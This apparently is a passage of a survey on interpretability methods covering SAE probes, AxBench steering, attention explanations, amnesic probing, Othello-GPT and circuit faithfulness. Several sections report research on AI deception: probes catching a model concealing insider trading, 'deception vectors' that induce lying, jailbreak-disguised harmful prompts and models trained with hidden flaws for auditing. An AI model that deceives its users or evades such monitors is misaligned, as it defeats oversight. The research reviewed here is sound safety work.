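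The training data, 4,046 examples in all, combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks, such as role-play scripts, to make harmful prompts harder to spot. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contains. The out-of-distribution test set had 3,850 examples. It used other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

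A plain linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted that a probe on a few SAE latents would do slightly worse than this on familiar prompts and might do better on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse than the linear probe. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had been trained on web text, and further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

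They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the SAE's latents. On familiar prompts, this probe's AUC was about 0.002 lower than that of the probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower, so the SAE had lost information that matters for recognising harmful intent in new settings.

The SAEs did help the linear probe somewhat. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the classes responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new data. They think other methods could have found the problem, but they are not sure they would have noticed it without the SAEs.

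### Does sparse probing test the decomposition?

The result contributed to DeepMind's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, but that a negative answer concerns interpretability in general and gives little evidence of how well SAEs decompose activations. Even if an SAE split every activation into human-understandable concepts with nothing missing, he argued, a probe on a handful of those concepts might still generalise no better than a linear probe on the raw activations.

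One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that "harmful intent" is not a single concept for the model. Smith and colleagues had already admitted in their post that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. "Harmful intent" may depend on many concepts at once, and an SAE can represent a misleading shortcut as cleanly as the real signal.

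Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his objection is much weaker against the reconstruction test, where the probe could use every dimension. An SAE with nothing missing would reproduce the activations exactly, so a linear probe would score the same on the reconstructions as on the original activations. The 0.048 drop in the probe's score is direct evidence that the decomposition was incomplete.

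Marks also described a comparison he would accept, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three of their shifted tasks. They asked OpenAI's o1, rather than people, to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted inputs for two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. The gains were much smaller than the drop the shift had caused, and three tasks are too few to be conclusive.

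### AxBench

Researchers also use SAE latents to steer models, and the obvious simpler alternative is to prompt the model for what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods on two tasks, recognising a concept in a text and making the model write about it. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so in principle each had a matching latent. For each concept, the researchers used a language model to help generate 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

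For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with any zero scores 0, so a method can't win by just repeating a phrase like "Golden Gate Bridge".

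These are the averages over the four layers for the methods that matter most here:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the concept to a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activations of the two sets of examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
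| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | Uses no training examples | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | Takes the latent that best separates them | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Counts words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference-in-means, which takes one subtraction, beat the SAE at both tasks. Its lead at steering was small, and it won on only about 60% of concepts, whereas prompting beat the SAE on about 95%. Prompting also improved sharply with model size. On Gemma-2-2B, the best result for ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, was close to prompting, but on Gemma-2-9B prompting was far ahead. This suggests that prompting may be harder to beat on larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

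The SAEs' low detection score is largely due to how the latents were chosen. Choosing them with the training examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so in most cases the dictionary did contain a latent that tracked the concept, but the published description pointed to a worse one. Wu and colleagues accept that these automatic descriptions explain part of the SAEs' poor results. The bag of words is a problem for all the other methods. It scored 0.914 without using the model, probably because texts that a language model writes about a concept contain distinctive words, and the best method scored only 0.028 higher by reading activations.

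The table also shows that methods that detect a concept well do not necessarily steer towards it well. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. Choosing SAE features that were better detectors did not improve the SAE's steering.

### Choosing latents by their effect

That last result suggests that Wu and colleagues may have steered with the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) argued that some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input while others mainly change the output, and that few do both. One latent in Gemma-2-2B activates strongly on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up, the model's text hardly changed until it collapsed into repeating "school". Another latent, whose direction promotes the word "hair", rarely activates on that word, but turning it up produced fluent sentences about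 hair.

To find latents of the useful kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when the model's output layer reads it directly. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," with the latent turned up, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. It takes a single run per latent and no labelled data.

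On AxBench's Gemma-2-9B tasks, Arad and colleagues steered using only SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1. This scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they described as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. But when Arad and colleagues reran SAE steering without the filter, it also scored higher than Wu and colleagues had reported, at 0.293 and 0.387, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the language model's ratings were unstable. Compared with that rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

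The comparison with other methods is also uneven. The filtered scores average only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the figures for LoRA and the other methods come from the original paper and cover all the concepts. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent failed. Arad and colleagues have good evidence that the original test underestimated SAE steering, but prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, roughly twice the filtered SAEs' score.

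Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to concepts using the tags on Stack Exchange posts as labels. They also discarded latents with low output scores and tuned the steering strength for each remaining latent, using 20 strengths and 20 instructions where AxBench had used 14 and 10. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but stayed behind prompting. SAE steering now had labels, latent selection and more tuning than was used for the published LoRA score, so the near-tie doesn't show that the two methods perform equally under the same conditions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by how strongly they correlate with the target behaviour misses some of the best ones for steering.

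These replies narrow the verdict on SAE steering by showing that SAEs with well-chosen latents can compete with some methods that train on examples, though they still do worse than prompting.

### What a defeat counts against

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim. If the goal is to get a model to write about baseball, prompting is the right comparison, and it works better. But its success is irrelevant to the claim that a latent controls how much the model writes about baseball, because the latent can have that effect even if prompting works better.

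When a method loses to another that reads activations, as SAE probes lost to linear probes, the information was in the activations and the method failed to use it well. This counts against the method but leaves open whether reading activations is worthwhile. If the method loses to something that never uses the model's internals, such as a prompt or a word count, then the task cannot show the value of using them, but the loss doesn't show that the structure the method found is wrong.

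Marks, by contrast, counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier rather than interpretability if nobody examines the direction it has learned, even though it reads activations. On this view, DeepMind's result is evidence against the usefulness of understanding a model's concepts for this task, not only against SAEs. The linear probe's near-perfect score still suggests that access to activations helps, which matters to a company that wants cheap monitoring, but it gives researchers no evidence that human-readable concepts are useful.

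Two of Marks's examples involve baselines that don't use the model's internals. He and his colleagues had applied SAEs to Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, where a classifier meant to predict professions also picks up on gender. In their method, a person inspects the latents the classifier relies on and removes those that concern gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also does well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still expects interpretability to help where nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted concept. Gendered words are easy to list, but it is much harder to write examples that distinguish a model that states its own beliefs from one that repeats the user's.

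The other example is an auditing game, in which teams look for a hidden flaw that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model. SAE-based techniques seemed the best tools for this until semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, proved a good baseline. Marks treats this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is needed less often than he had believed. But semantic search requires the training data, so an outside auditor with only the model's weights could not use it.

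## Test whether the model uses the information that was found

A probe can outperform every random-network baseline and every competing method and still find information that does not affect the model's behaviour. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it in the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

The prediction needs to be specific, because almost any large disturbance to the activations changes the output. If a model relies on parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information should hurt its predictions more than deleting a similar amount of other information, and changing "noun" to "verb" in the activations should make the model predict verbs.

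### Attention weights

Attention weights might seem not to need this test, since they are visibly part of the computation. The dispute about them began with recurrent networks, which were common before transformers. These networks read a text word by word and produce a vector h_t for each word, called its hidden state. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight α_t, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average

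h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t

Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and read the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. If the network classified a film review as negative and gave "waste" most of the weight, "waste" seemed to be the reason.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this reading on text classification, question answering and inference tasks. It first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word was left out. The rankings agreed only weakly. On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately.

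"Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. For each text, it shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts a few words had most of the weight, yet shuffling made little difference. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found weights close to the maximum possible difference. In one negative review, moving the emphasis from "waste" to "was" gave essentially the same prediction.

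One exception was a network that detected diabetes in hospital discharge notes, where shuffling the attention weights on positive cases changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words are enough to identify these cases. They suspect that shuffling matters less in other tasks because a recurrent network's hidden state for one word also contains information from the words around it. The network can therefore move weight from "waste" to "was" and lose little information. This makes a heatmap over words misleading, but it doesn't mean that the attention layer is doing nothing.

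### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitute weights were not real alternatives. A trained component computes the weights, and the rest of the network learned alongside it. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output, which makes its success unsurprising.

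A fair alternative, on their account, is a whole second model whose attention layer produces different weights across the dataset. They trained such models with the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the new model's predictions and the original's, and the second rewards the new model for attention weights that diverge from the original's. A larger λ emphasizes divergence more. On IMDb, one of these adversarial models matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights (an average divergence of 0.41, where the maximum is 0.69). But for a given divergence, the predictions changed much more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

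Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention at all. On one news-classification dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights on every word. Shuffling the attention weights of such a model will do little, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from the later tests. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds. The attention weights varied a lot from seed to seed on negative diabetes cases, which makes the adversarial weights there less remarkable.

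Finally, they gave the weights to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
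| From an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most on three of the four datasets, and the adversarial weights usually harmed it. This is good evidence that the original weights pick out informative words. But, much like a probe's accuracy, it only shows what another network can do with the weights, not that the original network reached its answers because of those words.

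Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that adversarial attention weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who wants the single true explanation of a prediction. They argue that attention can still be *an* explanation, plausible and useful without being the only one. The debate therefore narrowed the original reading of heatmaps but didn't completely refute it.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate over attention as explanation had relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that later formal arguments against using attention to explain transformers are wrong. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the result and report that this part has a causal role in predicting the output.

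### Probes find properties the task did not need

The dispute about attention was over how to intervene. Most probing studies at the time did not intervene, and took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model relies on the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) constructed a case in which that inference would necessarily be wrong.

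They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this version, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They then froze the network and trained a probe on separate sentences to tell past tense from present.

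After this restricted training, one network scored 82.8% on tense, where guessing gives 50%. The same network scored 82.9% after training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Ravichander and colleagues also kept the verbs and nouns in the probe's test data out of its training data, so memorising individual words, which control tasks detect, could not explain the accuracy.

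Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings and used the full training data, accuracy on tense for this network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a probe on the finished network had partly been measuring the embeddings. But even with random embeddings, restricted and mixed training gave nearly equal scores, and both were above chance.

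An artificial task showed the same thing more clearly. The network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

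These were small recurrent and bag-of-words models, so the figures are weak evidence about current transformers. But in a model of any size, a property can be readable because it helps with the task, because it came with the inputs, or because nothing in training removed it, and probe accuracy alone doesn't show which.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed to delete the property and see what the model loses. They measured how well BERT predicts words after removing information such as parts of speech.

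Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the property and removes the directions that the classifier relies on. It repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. One control removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct labels back and retrains its output layer, to test whether the missing property accounts for the damage.

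BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy when it could see the word. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech reduced accuracy to 12%, whereas removing random directions reduced it to 56%. Removing information about phrase boundaries made no difference, although a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for word prediction across the six properties tested, though six is a very small sample.

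The null result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final layer when the word is visible. Accuracy fell somewhat when Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed the boundary information from middle layers. A model can use information in earlier layers and retain it in later ones without using it again, so whether researchers find that the model uses it depends on where they intervene.

### Removing too much

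To remove dependency labels, which mark grammatical roles such as subject and object, INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing random directions also reduced it to 12%. Restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 74%, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that INLP had also removed unrelated features.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even in favourable conditions. Suppose a model predicts someone's profession, and its activations have one coordinate m for profession and another g for gender. The profession classifier reads only m. A researcher who wants to delete gender from the activations trains a probe for it. Ideally the probe would use only g, but profession and gender are correlated in the data, so putting some weight on m can separate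 the two groups by a wider margin. Kumar and colleagues show that a standard classifier will then also use m, even if g alone would give 100% accuracy.

With invented numbers, let the probe's direction be (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out changes the profession coordinate from m to

m′ = m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8g) = 0.64m − 0.48g

The profession classifier had ignored gender, but the projection meant to remove gender makes its input depend on gender. For someone with m = 1 and g = 2, m′ is −0.32, so the predicted profession flips. Accuracy may drop, and a researcher using amnesic probing would take the drop as evidence that the classifier had used gender. Repeating the projection may remove more of the activation each round, until nothing useful remains.

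*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the original experiments and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average activation of everything else to the average for that label. LEACE comes with a proof that no linear classifier can recover the property afterwards. BERT's word prediction accuracy is 94.1% before any removal. The figures below give its accuracy after each removal, with the result for removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

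| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Removing random directions with INLP did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. Under the test's rule, those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. For fine parts of speech, this reverses the original result, probably because INLP needed 765 projections in the rerun and only 585 in the original. Removing 765 directions deletes nearly the whole space, so it hardly matters which ones are removed first.

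The gentler methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but they change the size of the effect. With these methods, removing dependency labels causes a drop of 7 to 15 points instead of 85. Fine parts of speech now rank clearly above dependency labels in importance.

Deleting 12 to 45 random directions from 768 does almost no harm, so the random control is a weak test of these methods, as it was for the sentiment direction. The restoration test is more convincing. With the correct labels added back, accuracy reached about 97% for both methods on all three properties, while INLP reached only 87% for dependency labels. However, all of these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so if BERT also reads a property nonlinearly, the 7 to 15 points are too low.

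### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Removing information from a model can show that the model depends on it, but this tests only the prediction that performance will fall. Changing the information allows a more specific prediction. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered what a model encodes about relative clauses and measured how its verb agreement changed.

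The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of moves from games of Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly, although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. It might have memorised patterns in the move lists, or worked out which pieces were on the board and used that.

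The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same one-hidden-layer probes got about 26% wrong when trained on a network with random weights. By itself, this would have shown only that the board state could be read from the network, and it would have been open to the same doubts as the probes for tense.

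They then picked a square, such as one with a black piece, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified that piece as white. Under the rules of Othello, changing a piece changes which moves are legal. If the model uses the board that the probe found, it should now predict the legal moves for the edited board. It did, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that can't arise in legal play, which the model could not have memorised.

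Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model does represent the board linearly. The original probes were trained to classify pieces as black or white, but the model represents them as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Because the players alternate, a direction that separates black from white on black's turns gives the opposite answer on white's turns, so a single linear probe can't get both right. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were highly accurate, and adding a vector to the model's activations was enough to edit its representation of the board.

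So the claim that the model uses a representation of the board held up, but the claim that this representation is nonlinear was overturned. The intervention had tested only the first claim, since the nonlinear probe could find and effectively alter the right information without matching how the model stores it.

Later work suggests that the model may not need to keep track of the whole board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that models trained on Othello tend to treat boards alike when they allow the same next moves. This fits the original experiment, whose measure of success was the list of legal moves, but it counts against the broader idea that such a model has a complete picture of the game that it can apply to any new task.

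### Contrast-consistent search

The rules of Othello determine what is on every square, but there is no similar reference for checking a probe of what a language model "knows", especially on questions where people don't know the answer either. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations without labels, relying only on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

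Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). It first normalises the activations of the two groups separately, to remove the general difference between texts ending in "Yes" and in "No". Then it trains a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

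The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term pushes the lower output towards 0. Together, the terms favor a probe that confidently rates one of the two statements true and the other false.

Truth has this structure, and it was natural to think that few other features would. CCS was also on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten question-answering datasets. It stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers, which suggested that it was finding something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

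Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Let h(q) be any yes-or-no feature of a question, for example whether it mentions a bird. Define a probe with

p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

If the question mentions a bird, the outputs are 1 and 0. If it doesn't, they are 0 and 1. In both cases they add up to 1 and the lower one is 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible. CCS answers a question by averaging p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which here equals h(q), so the "truth" this probe reports is whether the question mentions a bird.

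The proof only concerns what the CCS loss permits. A real CCS probe is linear and can only find features that the activations make available to it, so training might still find truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making another feature prominent. When they added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to each prompt at random, CCS tended to learn which word was there instead of whether the film review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict what Alice thought. Other unsupervised methods failed in similar ways, and Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

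This overturned the claim that consistency identifies knowledge. The original accuracy figures remain valid, but CCS achieved them because the correct answer was often the most prominent feature it could find on clean datasets with standard prompts.

An intervention would have helped less here than it did for Othello. If editing the activations along a CCS direction had changed the model's answers, that would show that the model uses the direction, but not whether the direction represents the truth or Alice's opinion. Editing a direction for Alice's opinion could have the same effect on a model that tends to agree with Alice. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs cases in which the truth and Alice's opinion differ, and a prediction for each.

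### Truth and deception in larger models

Supervised probes have a defined target because researchers choose the labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained several kinds of probe on simple true and false statements, then intervened on the model's activations along the probes' directions. This could make Llama models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Probes that classified about equally well differed in how much their directions affected the output. The most effective direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

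Studies of deception have more often shown that information can be read from a model without testing whether the model uses it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. That is strong evidence that deception is readable in these settings, and it may be enough for a monitor. It doesn't show that this information affects whether the model deceives. The probe could be responding to something that accompanies deception in all the test cases, such as a scenario about wrongdoing.

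In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) extracted "deception vectors" from a reasoning model and used them to detect deception with 89% accuracy. Adding the vectors to the model's activations produced deception suited to the context in 40% of cases, without any instruction to deceive. This shows that the vectors can cause deception, but the model may not rely on them when it lies without this intervention.

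Removing the direction during unprompted deception would test that more directly, though the result would depend on further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three such assumptions for studies that combine probing with ablation. The information must sit in a small enough part of the activations for researchers to target it, the ablation must remove all of it, and the change in behaviour must reflect only the concept under test. The last assumption is especially hard to meet for deception. A model that stops lying after an ablation may have become honest, or may have lost track of the situation that gave it a reason to lie. Researchers could tell these apart by asking it about the situation and by checking that it still performs well on tasks that need the same planning but no deceit.

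## Repeat the intervention with different design choices

Researchers got different estimates of how much BERT relied on dependency labels when they deleted the labels in different ways. Every ablation or patching experiment involves similar choices about what to put in place of the removed activations, where in the model to do it and how to measure the effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Repeating an experiment with other reasonable choices helps to show how much of the result comes from the setup rather than the model.

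### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and outputting the one that remains.

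Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Three classes carry out the main steps:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They look back at the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the last word. They pick up this signal and turn the attention of the next heads away from "John".
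- Name mover heads also work at the last word. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Negative name mover heads counteract the name movers by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Previous token heads and induction heads together give the model a second way to detect the repetition. Backup heads, the last class, take over when researchers remove the name movers.

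To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it and measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" survived:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

The average logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" replaced the output of each attention head outside its proposed circuit with that head's mean output on sentences with three unrelated names, like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This mean keeps what all such sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name. The paper didn't use zeros because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output.

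### What each choice tests

| Choice | Option | What the experiment then tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero | Whether the behaviour survives without anything the component supplies, even what is the same for every input |
| | Mean over a set of prompts | Whether it survives without the information that varies across those prompts |
| | Value from another prompt | Whether it survives when the component carries information about a different input |
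| | Value from a noisy input | Whether it survives when the input is garbled in a way the model never met in training |
| | Optimised constant | How well the model could do with no information from the component |
| What to replace | A whole component | Whether any later component needs its output |
| | A single connection | Whether one particular later component needs it |
| Token positions | All | Whether the component matters anywhere in the text |
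| | Specific ones | Whether it matters where the explanation places it |
| Direction | Remove from a normal run | Whether the model can manage without it |
| | Restore in a corrupted run | Whether it can bring the answer back |
| Metric | Logit difference | Whether the model prefers the right answer to one rival |
| | Probability | How likely the right answer is among all possible tokens |
| | KL divergence | Whether the whole output distribution stays the same |

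Removing a head and restoring it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one recovers the answer in a corrupted run. If both heads are needed, removing one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

An invented circuit shows how much the replacement value can matter. Suppose that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is

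D = g · s + h

The circuit supplies s, which measures how strongly its heads favour "Mary". Components outside the circuit supply g, which is high whenever the grammar calls for a name, and h, which adds a small extra preference for one name. On the original prompt, s = 1.75, g = 2 and h = 0.5, so D = 4. To score the circuit, the researcher keeps s and replaces g and h.

| Replacement | g | h | D | Recovered |
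|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Value from a prompt with the answer "John" | 2 | −0.5 | 3 | 75% |

All three scores are correct. Zeros remove the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit fails if the claim is that it completes the sentence unaided. The mean keeps that signal, and the circuit does well if the claim is only that it picks between two names. The circuit scores lower with the last method than with the mean because the last method pushes the model towards the wrong name.

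### New scores for old circuits

When Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit, nearly every choice they varied changed the result:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the circuit's token positions taken into account, the median was well over 100%.
- Activations from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.
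- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Computing the means from more prompts raised it. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per sentence template.
- Sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went…, John gave…") scored higher than those that name him second.

Of these changes, ablating connections instead of whole heads matters most. Wang and colleagues described which heads send information to which, but they tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. That leaves every connection among the circuit's heads in place, including some that are not part of the circuit, so the reported 87% is a correct measurement of a slightly different circuit. Ablating connections tests their claim more closely, and it gave a score above the full model's.

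Two other circuits were just as sensitive to design choices. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated its connections, replacing activations with their means gave much better scores than replacing them with activations from other prompts. Testing the circuit only at the positions its discoverers had named lowered the scores, which suggests that it also matters at other positions.

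The other circuit helps Pythia-2.8b recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When the rest of the model's activations were replaced with ones from prompts about a player of a different sport, the circuit got every answer wrong. But replacing the entire model's activations this way also gives 0%, because the replacements carry the name of a wrong sport. Replacing them with mean activations gives about 33%, the same as guessing. So the 0% doesn't show that the circuit is useless, and Miller and colleagues say it doesn't refute the original hypothesis. The circuit's discoverers wanted to find where recall happens, not every component involved.

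### Scores above 100%

A circuit that recovers 150% of the full model's preference for the right answer is not better than one that recovers 87%. The ablation must have removed something that was weakening that preference.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a much larger overshoot. They studied how Pythia-70m reads ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". Their measure of faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses, subtracts what the model does with everything ablated:

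faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

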